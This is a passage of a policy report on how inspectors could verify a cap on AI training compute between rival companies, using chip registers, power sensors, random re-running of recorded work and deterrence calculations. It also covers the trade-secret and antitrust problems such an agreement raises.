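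| 320 at one site | 0.45 MW | 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, MIRI's cap | Almost certainly not |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Dividing 16,000 chips between three buildings makes the buildings harder to find, but all 16,000 are still missing from the register. The paper warns that sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, so a register that exempted small owners would leave a gap.

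### Location checks on the chip

A chip could also help prove where it is. A server at a known place sends it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. With several servers, an inspector can work out roughly which region the chip is in without entering the building.

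According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the main weakness is that a well-resourced owner could extract the chip's key. A device near the server could then answer while the chip was being used elsewhere. A chip that stops answering should also count against A, unless A can hand over the broken chip.

Baker and colleagues discuss a stricter version in which a chip stops working unless it regularly receives a new licence. This would make smuggled chips useless, even if nobody found them. But whoever issued the licences could shut down a rival's computers in a dispute, so several parties would have to approve any refusal to renew a licence.

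Smuggling, older chips and distributed training affect the methods differently:

| Method | Smuggling | Older chips | Distributed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | The registered buyer may not have the chip | Sellers may have kept no register | Little effect if the register includes small owners |
| Counting on site | Shows that declared chips are missing, but not where they went | Little effect if inspectors count every model | More sites to visit |
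| Satellite and thermal images | Little effect | Easier to see, because they need more power | Smaller sites, which are harder to see |
| Electricity records | Little effect | Easier to see, for the same reason | Smaller loads, which look like ordinary businesses |
| Location checks | A missing or distant answer reveals the move, unless the owner has extracted the key | Most lack the necessary security | Little effect |

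Older chips might be easier to buy without leaving a record, but they would be considerably harder to hide. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is about a third as fast as an H100, so Company A would need about 100,000 of them for the 90-day run. At an assumed 0.8 kW each, they would draw 80 MW instead of 45 MW.

### Monitoring the declared chips

After inspectors learn where A's chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. In 90 days, 200,000 chips provide 432 million chip-hours, of which a forbidden run would take about 69 million. A must account for enough of those hours that a forbidden run could not fit into the rest, but the inspectors don't have to understand everything A does.

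**Network monitors.** A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between machines, so the inspector can compare it with what the declared job should send. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could add some taps to existing data centres. The most informative taps would have to sit between individual chips, which would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware. Taps are also useless on encrypted traffic unless A shares the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record the traffic for later checking without needing a processor that both sides trust. The design is only schematic so far, and someone would still have to judge from the recorded evidence whether what the chips did was allowed.

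It may be simpler to limit how much data can pass. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to everything else. For a model with a trillion two-byte weights, one full exchange of updates is two terabytes, while a thousand-word answer to a customer is a few kilobytes. The group could therefore serve customers but could hardly take part in a normal training run. An inspector could enforce the limit by controlling the cables, without reading any of A's code. Distributed training again weakens the method, because stopping a run that exchanges data 500 times less often requires a much tighter limit.

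**Power sensors.** A chip draws power in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it answers users. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test in which a sensor clamped around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson fitted a detector only to permitted work, meaning idling and answering users, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a day-long test, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

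This is probably the most encouraging experiment of 2026 on checking declared chips, but it involved one chip and a very small model. If every chip in A's fleet had its own sensor and raised false alarms at the same rate, the fleet would produce about 23,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm. Inspectors could ignore most false alarms by acting only when thousands of chips raised alarms together, as they would in a forbidden run.

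The detector is also easy to sabotage, because it learns what permitted work looks like from recordings made on A's chips. When Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one of the disguised runs and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to control the recording sessions and later run disguised training themselves to check that the alarm goes off. They would also need recordings from several days, because a detector fitted to a few minutes from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of permitted work on other days.

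Kimpson summarises two other tests from 2026, whose detectors learned from labelled examples of training. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98% across nine types of chip. Both did worse when the operator disguised training by using a diluted form of a light method that changes only a small number of added weights. Detection fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's test and to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's, where an additional check restored it to at least 98%. Kimpson didn't test this disguise. It matters less for A and B's cap than for a rule on post-training, because a company would be unlikely to train a new frontier model that way.

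**Security features in the chips.** AI chips could keep the records themselves. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which could log every job and sign the log with a secret key. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties put encrypted information into a chip, run a program they have both approved and receive only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology.

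These features would give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip does, but company A owns the chips and can take its time attacking them. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own versions of such technologies and those of its competitor AMD. In October 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They used the keys to forge proof that an Nvidia chip was running in its protected mode. The attack requires physical access to the server, which A has.

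An update can't fix a flaw in the hardware, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. They therefore see advantages in separate monitoring devices, which makers can design for security rather than speed.

### Re-running recorded work

Sensors and taps can show that chips are doing something A didn't declare. To test whether A's declarations are true, an inspector can repeat some of the work and see whether the result is the same. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the basic method for training, in which the developer logs snapshots of the weights and the data used, so that an inspector can replay parts of the run. For company A, it might work like this:

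1. **Record.** While a job runs, A saves a snapshot of the model's weights every half hour. It also keeps the code, the settings and the data that the model learned from between snapshots, in the right order.
2. **Commit.** A sends the inspector a hash of each record the same day, which fixes the record without revealing it.
3. **Sample.** Once the hashes have arrived, the inspector picks chips and times at random. A must not be able to predict the choice.
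4. **Repeat.** A loads the records for each chosen period onto computers that both sides trust. These start from the first snapshot and do the recorded work again.
5. **Compare.** The inspector checks the result against A's next snapshot, and the time the work should have taken against the time A claimed.

The inspector can check customer service in the same way, by giving the model the recorded questions and comparing its answers with the recorded answers.

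Suppose A has used some chips for the forbidden run and declared that they were answering customers. When the inspector picks one of these chips, A must show an hour of customer work for it. If A invents the answers, rerunning the model won't reproduce them. If A generates real answers on another chip, it must then account for that chip's time. A could also submit the same hour of real work for two chips, so the inspector should look for duplicates.

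The timing in the last step closes another loophole. A could do 20 minutes of customer work, claim that it took an hour and use the other 40 minutes for training. The answers would still match. To catch this, the inspector has to estimate how fast A's chips should be, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Power sensors can help. Kimpson reports that power measurements set a much tighter limit on hidden computing once an inspector can re-run the declared work.

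Exact comparison is difficult too. Chips round numbers slightly as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition, and two honest runs may end with slightly different weights. A could use software that always adds in the same order, but this would slow some jobs and require changes to a lot of code. If the inspector instead accepts small differences, A could exploit that tolerance to forge a result. Two years after proposing an early version of this method in 2021, some of the same researchers published ways to fool it that take little computation. Baker and colleagues say that inspectors would need further tests, which nobody has fully developed, to detect such forgeries.

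A perfect match shows only that A's record is true, so the inspector still has to add up the computation used for each model and compare it with the cap.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose a share f of A's chip-time went to forbidden work and the inspector makes m random checks. The chance that at least one check finds it follows the same formula as the chance that at least one insider reports a violation:

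1 − (1 − f)^m

A few examples show how quickly the number of checks grows when the violation is small:

| Share of chip-time that is forbidden | Example | Chance of detection with 20 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 97% | 18 |
| 8% | 10^26 FLOP in six months | 81% | 36 |
| 1% | 2,000 chips | 18% | 299 |
| 0.16% | 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, MIRI's cap | 3% | 1,871 |

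The number of checks an inspector needs depends on the share of chips doing forbidden work, not on the size of the fleet. If A uses 16% of its chips for forbidden work, an inspector needs 18 checks to catch it, whether A has 200,000 chips or two million. The same formula works for counting chips on site. If 5% of the chips on the register are missing, an inspector who asks to see 60 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

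The formula assumes that:

- the inspector samples chip-hours, since A could otherwise put the forbidden run down as one job among thousands
- A fixes its records before it learns what the inspector has chosen
- the choices are random and independent, and cover the whole period of the forbidden run
- a check always exposes forbidden work when it lands on it, and never fails an honest record

The last assumption is the least realistic. If a check recognises only half of the forged records it examines, 16% of forbidden work is as hard to catch as 8%, and 20 checks find it 81% of the time. False alarms mainly make small violations harder to detect. If 1% of honest records fail because of software faults, an inspector who makes 299 checks should expect about three failures from a fully compliant company. A company that used 1% of its chips for forbidden work would produce about six, and the inspector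 could easily mistake these for bad luck. With 16% forbidden work there would be about 50 failures, too many for software faults to explain.

Random checks are therefore a good way to enforce A and B's cap, but they would work well for MIRI's only if inspectors can do thousands of them with very few errors.

### A data centre that both sides trust

Re-running work requires computers, and neither company would want to use the other's. A could fake the result if it repeated the work on its own chips, but it would lose control of its code, data and model weights if the inspector took the records away.

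Baker and colleagues suggest a small, shared cluster of chips that each side protects against the other. The inspector supplies and operates the machines, so A can't tamper with the test. A controls the building around them and supervises the operators. A large amount of information can go in, but A checks what people carry out, blocks radio signals and allows only a short message to leave, such as "the records match".

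The cluster doesn't have to be large. Suppose the inspector wants to repeat five minutes of a job that ran on 10,000 chips. A cluster with 1,000 similar chips could do this in 50 minutes if it had enough memory, so 20 such checks would take less than a day.

The harder problem is choosing the chips. If they are the same kind as A's, they might contain a hidden flaw that helps A cheat, particularly if A or its government influenced the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues suggest having A convert its code to run on the inspector's own hardware as a cross-check, though the results would match only approximately. Two American companies that buy from Nvidia might accept its chips without much worry. The United States and China probably wouldn't, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computers "a tall order".

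### How soon the methods could be ready

Three groups published detailed assessments in 2024 and 2025, and none thought the technical methods were ready. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a mutually verified data centre to process the evidence. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and secret military uses of AI, so an agreement between two companies might need less time.

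*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which MIRI published in November 2024, says most of the methods it covers need years of research. But it estimates that engineers could design and test one device, a secure processor that sits beside an existing AI chip, in less than two years and then add it to chips already in use. The processor can save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. MIRI says inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately.

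Baker and colleagues say more about the order in which these methods could be ready than about the dates. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need the least preparation. Sensors and some network taps come next, because inspectors could add them to existing machines, though monitoring every chip might take millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Secure chips may take longest, since companies might have to replace their existing chips.

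The results of 2026 don't change this picture much. Sensors have made the most visible progress, but the tests that Kimpson describes used individual chips or simulated data centres. A frontier training run involves tens of thousands of chips, and a company determined to cheat would study the detector before choosing a disguise. Kimpson didn't test an operator who did that, and the disguise that reduced detection to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's test relied on knowledge of their detector. A pilot in a working data centre, with a separate team trying to hide a training run, would be much better evidence.

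Tracking new chips may be feasible sooner than any of these methods, because it relies on a few factories and ordinary record-keeping. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden computers is the part of verification most likely to fail when forbidden runs get smaller. Better monitors at declared sites wouldn't help find them.

### Using physical access instead

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that states need not wait for all this technology, because letting inspectors in can often replace it. If a chip has no secure way to confirm its location, an inspector can check it in person and leave a camera to show whether anyone moves it. If the chips' logs can't be trusted, inspectors can disconnect the fast cables between groups of chips and seal the sockets, so that the groups can still be used to serve customers but not to train a large model together.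 Inspectors could also supervise the recordings used to train a power sensor, which would prevent the sabotage that Kimpson found.

The argument is convincing for declared sites and a high cap like A and B's. The inspectors would have to verify a few physical facts about a known number of machines, and they could use cameras, seals and meters that already exist. This would take a lot of people, because somebody has to watch the cameras, and somebody has to open the seals whenever A repairs a server.

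Even with the right to enter any building, inspectors would need sales records, satellite images or a tip from an insider to know which one to search, so access can't replace a register of chips. Access also works less well for a ban on research, which inspectors can't check without reading the code.

As a last resort, inspectors could switch off any chips they can't monitor and use a power meter to check that they are off. This works even if the inspectors know nothing about the chips' security, but it is expensive. At $2 per chip per hour, 32,000 idle chips would cost company A about $46 million a month in lost use, which would give A a good reason to help develop monitors that let it switch the chips back on.

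## Trade secrets and competition law

An inspector can learn little about how a company trains its models from seals, meters and cameras, but much more from reading code and questioning engineers. If the inspector works for a competitor, the company may reveal methods that took years to develop. It may also break competition law, which forbids rivals to agree on how much they will produce.

### What an inspector learns

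*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what AI companies want to keep from outsiders, including a model's weights, its architecture (how its parts are arranged), its training methods and data, the procedures it uses to produce answers, and the details of its safeguards. Evaluators may need access to many of these. The paper is about safety evaluations, but an inspector enforcing a ban on research would also need much of this information, along with the company's plans.

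Losing these secrets can defeat the purpose of pacing, because a rival that learns them through inspections can speed up. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better architectures, halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. If company A's methods are four months ahead of company B's, A gets about 2^(4/8), or 1.4, times as much out of each operation. If B's visitors take those methods home, B can stay under the cap of 10^26 FLOP and still train a model that would previously have taken it 1.4×10^26. If A were a year ahead, the factor would be 2.8.

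Visitors can cause this loss without copying any files. FlashAttention, a published method, speeds up one of the main calculations in a language model by a claimed 7.6 times. A visiting engineer could easily remember an unpublished idea of the same kind. A could sue B for misusing a trade secret, but B would reply that its own engineers had thought of the idea.

Checking a compute cap exposes less confidential information than checking a research ban. A computer that both sides trust could estimate a training run's compute from the size of the model and its training data, and reveal only the result. No similar method exists for judging the purpose of research.

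### What the safeguards cost

Reuters reported in October 2026 that fear of leaks led Anthropic and OpenAI to seek control over what independent evaluators publish, and prompted talks about escorts and a ban on working inside two companies at once. AI companies hope to sell shares to the public at trillion-dollar valuations, so a leaked method could be very expensive. But most safeguards against leaks also make cheating harder to detect.

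Escorts overhear inspectors and also slow them down. Twenty random checks have a 97% chance of catching a forbidden run that takes 16% of A's chip-time, but if A could spare escorts for only five checks, the chance would fall to 58%. The agreement could require A to supply enough escorts, and could let inspectors search logs and hold interviews without an escort.

A could also insist that inspectors use its own computers, which it can search for copied files. But A could then see every file the inspectors opened and every search they made. If they knew from sales records that A had received 215,000 chips, they could not store that figure on these computers without A being able to see it. A computer that belongs to the inspectors but never leaves A's building would probably suit both sides better.

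A ban on working at two companies at once would prevent anyone from comparing them closely. Someone who knew both companies' chip fleets might notice that A uses twice as many chips as B to serve the same number of customers. Good evaluators are also scarce. METR worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. If the ban covered whole organisations, five developers would need five organisations as capable as METR. Applying the ban to individuals would be less wasteful. Each team could send a few standard ratios, such as chips per million customer requests, to a neutral body for comparison.

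A waiting period before inspectors may join a competitor should last about as long as the secrets stay valuable. If the competitor would have found the inspected company's methods by itself in four months, a four-month wait removes most of the advantage of hiring the inspector, though an unusual idea may stay secret for years. Such waits may be unenforceable in California, where most of the leading American developers are based, because its courts generally reject contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. The inspectors' employer could keep paying them during the wait, or a statute could require the wait, as Congress did for bank examiners.

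A neutral body that tells B only whether A complied protects A's methods, but its staff might miss something in the raw evidence that B's engineers would have recognised. Keeping every company's records in one place would also make the body a tempting target for spies, so it should examine the records on the companies' premises.

### What inspectors need to hide

Inspectors also have information to protect, such as their test questions. Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy" problem, in which each side needs information that the other has good reason to withhold, and they find that existing methods rarely protect the evaluator. If a company sees the test questions, they may end up in its training data, and the model's score would then mean little. A company can record any question sent to a model on its own servers. This is partly why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a semi-private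 version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and not on the fully secret one. Even without seeing the questions, a company that knows the scoring method can build its model to score well.

Under a pacing agreement, inspectors mainly have to hide what they suspect and which records they will check next. If an inspector asks a company about one group of chips, the company learns that somebody suspects that group and may work out which employee talked. The inspector could instead request records for ten groups, nine of them chosen at random. The company couldn't tell which group was suspected, and the other nine would serve as random checks.

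A company under inspection has a right to know the rule it must follow and how inspectors will decide whether it has broken that rule. Otherwise an honest company couldn't be sure it was complying, and a hostile inspector could invent a standard afterwards.

### A joint slowdown under American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and usually agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the justification. In a June 2026 analysis in Lawfare, Felstead warns that courts might treat a joint pause the same way, because it is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

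*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the second promise more favorably, but it would give a rival's inspectors nothing to check.

Safety may not count as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this in court,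 since a company that lost would owe three times the damages it had caused. State attorneys general could also sue, even if the federal government supported the agreement.

The risk depends on the design. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, every developer should stop work on similar models until it is safe to resume. They describe four versions, which Felstead uses to compare the legal risk:

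| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual agreement | Developers promise each other to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another's products |
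| Legal duty | A statute requires developers to pause | Largely disappears |

Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also prove the companies made an agreement. Judges have a further reason to be wary of verification, since ordinary cartels often collapse because their members can't tell who is cheating, and a good system of mutual inspection would solve that problem for them too.

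### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for pacing, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement when the heads of the other three publicly endorsed Amodei's essay (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the employees' letter of July. They don't object to any company slowing down on its own.

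The case looks hard to win. Courts usually want more evidence of an agreement than similar public statements. The subscribers may also struggle to show what they lost. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent ruling against consumers who said that Google's contracts had held back innovation in search. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available.

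The case was still going in November, when the judge refused to separate the claims against SpaceX's AI business from the rest (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). If the court decides that public replies to an essay can amount to an agreement, even a voluntary pause will become risky. Anthropic's offer to slow down if others verifiably did the same would be an obvious piece of evidence.

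### Inspection as an exchange of information

The checks could break the law even if the slowdown didn't. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* lists prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans as the information competitors should be most careful about sharing. Budgets and planning meetings are among the best places to look for a hidden data centre, but they cover most of these subjects, so it would be safer for a neutral body to examine them than for B's staff.

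Using a neutral body still leaves a legal risk. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a case against hotels in Atlantic City that had supplied confidential data on prices and occupancy to the same software company, which recommended room rates. Another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels the year before. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) concludes that both decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. An inspector that collected A's and B's plans and advised each on how fast to train would be doing something similar. It would be less open to objection if it compared each company's records with a fixed, published cap and reported only whether the company had complied. The analogy is uncertain, since the hotel cases are about prices and the Atlantic City ruling only lets the case proceed.

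Using embedded evaluators mostly avoids competition-law problems. Holland & Knight notes that a company can admit evaluators without coordinating with its competitors, and that Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for the rest of the industry. The legal risk begins when one company's willingness to slow down depends on a promise from a competitor.

### Ways to make an agreement lawful

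In his September essay, Amodei said the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, did not think the companies needed a waiver to talk about safety. Both may be right, because talking about safety is legally much easier than agreeing to slow down.

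The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for antitrust, could issue guidance on which kinds of cooperation they will accept. They were already rewriting their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, said it was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover threats from AI (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). The current version, from 2014, reassures companies sharing technical information about attacks. Mondaq notes that extending it to AI would not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or release dates.

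Companies can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and request a review letter stating whether the department would sue. This would suit A and B, whose plan consists of one cap, one six-month period and a list of records to share. Neither a favourable letter nor guidance binds courts, states or private plaintiffs, though judges may find both persuasive. Woodward offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern and said nobody had asked for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

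**A statutory exemption.** Congress could also protect companies from private lawsuits. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research ventures gentler treatment, but Holland & Knight considers its protection for pacing only partial. The Act mainly helps companies that do research together, not companies that agree to do less of it. Officials have shown little enthusiasm for a new exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division before Woodward, argues that legitimate work on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. His argument covers conversations about safety, but it doesn't settle whether A and B may agree to cap their training runs.

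The government could run the scheme itself. If a statute required every frontier developer to observe the cap, A and B would be obeying the law, not making a deal. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. The government might also use the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that officials have approved and supervise. The Trump administration used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Using it to make companies produce less would be much harder to justify.

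The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) describes a panel of antitrust specialists who were asked in November about a joint slowdown. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance or review letters could help. They disagreed about whether the rule of reason was adequate for judging a slowdown. One member argued that the 1978 decision might forbid agencies to weigh safety against competition, and that agencies lack the expertise to do it.

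As of early December, no American agency seems to have approved a joint slowdown. The Justice Department published a memo on AI on 3 December. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department used the memo to remind companies of their duties under existing law and to say that it will not be a "general regulator" of AI. For now, a review letter looks like the most practical request, though two companies that wanted a binding pact would still risk lawsuits like the subscribers'.

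### European law

A pact between American companies could also break European law if it affected customers in Europe. Mayer Brown notes that EU regulators can act against an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement, so they could take an interest in B's inspections of A even if neither company had promised to slow down.

Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, cites a European precedent. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case shows that an agreement to hold back technology can be illegal even if it doesn't mention prices. But the carmakers held back a technology that would have reduced harm, whereas A and B would say they were holding back a dangerous one. European law can exempt agreements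 whose benefits reach consumers, though nobody has tested whether a lower risk of catastrophe would qualify.

### A cartel or a captured regulator

The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to the slowdown as a threat to competition. According to Loupia, he accuses the leading companies of forming a cartel, or a duopoly. Smaller competitors have similar worries. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" must not write the rules. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

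A training cap differs somewhat from an ordinary cartel because A and B could still cut prices and sell unlimited access to their existing models. But customers would wait longer for better models while both companies saved the cost of training them, so the cap could be profitable even if safety were a pretext.

A cap protects the leaders if the law extends it to every company, because no newcomer can then overtake them by training a larger model, and inspection costs burden small companies most. If only A and B observe the cap, smaller companies can catch up. Ferguson's suspicion of regulation combined with an exemption is therefore more convincing than the charge against a temporary pact between two companies. Such a pact would be easier to defend if the cap were public, expired on a fixed date and came with a ban on discussing prices or product launches.

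In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticizes the plan because he doesn't trust the industry to regulate itself. He thinks that Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. He also asks who would pay the embedded evaluators, since Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators paid that much by Anthropic's investors wouldn't be independent, he argues, and he expects those paid a fifth of it to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. He thinks bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

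The pay gap is a weakness, but probably not a fatal one. Bank examiners also earn much less than bankers, yet savings banks took more risks when they were examined less often. But those examiners had the backing of the state, which is Karpf's main point. Amodei wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. Karpf replies that Anthropic would be asking the state to impose practices the company has already adopted, which would give it an advantage over its rivals.

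The two objections favor different designs. Engineers on loan from a rival already earn frontier salaries and have a strong incentive to find fault, so a staff exchange largely answers Karpf's question about pay. But it also brings competitors into very close contact, which makes Sacks's charge harder to answer. Independent evaluators keep the competitors apart but are easier to capture. Government inspectors, paid from compulsory fees, would best answer both objections if the government could hire enough engineers who would otherwise earn $400,000 or more.

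## When the risk of being caught deters cheating

Inspectors don't have to find every violation, whoever employs them. They only have to find enough to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose company A gains G from breaking the agreement if nobody notices, and loses L if inspectors catch it. If p is the chance that they do, A can expect to gain, on average:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

Cheating doesn't pay when this is negative, which happens when:

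p > G / (G + L)

If the gain is 10 and the loss is 15, in whatever units A uses to value such things, the threshold is 10/25, or 40%. Inspectors who missed more than half of all violations could therefore still deter A. Other gains and losses give very different thresholds:

| Gain if nobody notices | Loss if inspectors catch A | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 10 | 15 | 40% |
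| 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 100 | 15 | 87% |

In the last row, A expects to gain much more from the forbidden model, perhaps because the model could build its own successors and keep A ahead permanently. An agreement is easier to enforce while the most a company can gain by cheating is a few months' lead.

A's decision depends on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. Managers who think they are cleverer than the inspectors may cheat under a system that would catch them. Inspectors could correct this by hiding test violations in practice exercises and publishing how many they found, but not how they found them.

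### Checks that fail together

Suppose three checks each have a 30% chance of catching A. If they are independent, the chance that at least one catches A is 1 − 0.7^3, or 66%, which is enough to deter A in the example. If they all fail for the same reason, the chance is still 30%, which is too low to deter A.

Baker and colleagues claim that states could eventually have six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They say any one layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself. If six independent layers each caught 30% of violations, together they would catch 88%.

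But some of the six share weaknesses. A company can weaken both whistleblower programmes and interviews by giving the secret work to a few loyal people. Taps and sensors both need a computer cluster that the two sides trust, and neither helps at a building that inspectors don't know about. If each pair counts as one layer, the four remaining layers catch 76%.

The chip-based layers also aren't ready. That leaves employees and intelligence agencies, which would together catch 51%. Two companies with no intelligence service would have only employees to rely on, who would catch 30%. The 30% is invented, and companies could add methods outside the six layers, such as inspectors who count chips and read purchase orders. But nobody has built a system with six independent layers, and treating the layers as independent fits accidental failures better than a company looking for a weakness common to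 several of them.

A's private knowledge makes this worse. Suppose each of the three checks catches 55% of violations at half of all companies and 5% at the other half, where staff are unusually loyal. Each check still catches 30% on average, and the three together catch 53%. But A knows whether its own staff are unusually loyal. If they are, its chance of being caught is only 14%, which is too low to deter it.

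Checks work best together when the same trick can't defeat them all. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a hidden underwater site could carry out a training run equivalent to 100,000 H100s, though only under demanding conditions. Heat would reveal such a site only in very shallow or calm water, and the site would be hard to find once built. But its construction would be difficult to hide, and its maintenance might be easy to see. An underground site is easier to build in secret, since the work can pass for mining, but probably easier to find later. Inspectors who watch for both construction and operation therefore leave fewer places to hide than they would with either check alone.

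### Catching a cheat in time

The 40% threshold assumes that A loses its gain when inspectors catch it. This is roughly true if they stop the run halfway. If they arrive after A has finished the model, A may keep much of its gain, because its engineers will remember what they learned even if it deletes the weights. If A keeps the whole gain and also suffers the penalty, deterrence requires p > G/L, or 67% in the example. The three independent checks would then fall just short of that. If A's lead is already so large that nobody can impose a penalty, catching it does no good.

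Inspectors should therefore spread their checks over the whole period. Suppose they make 20 random checks, one every four or five days, during a 90-day forbidden run that takes up 16% of A's chip-time. They would have an 83% chance of finding the run in its first half. If they made all 20 checks after the run ended, they would very probably find it, but A would already have the model.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia, examines how soon companies must learn of each other's unreleased progress for a slowdown agreement to last. In the model, two companies continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. If the risk of disaster is low, both companies race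 however good the monitoring is. If the risk is high enough, they can keep to a slower pace however late they learn of each other's progress. At risks in between, they can do so only if they learn of it soon enough.

A delay in detecting cheating matters because the cheat keeps its lead. Suppose pacing means developing at half speed, and company B discovers after six months that company A has been going at full speed. A is then ahead by three months of full-speed work, and B can't remove that lead by racing too. How long a delay the companies can tolerate depends strongly on how dangerous racing is. With the values from one of the paper's examples and a constant risk of disaster, raising that risk by half makes the tolerable delay about seven times as long.

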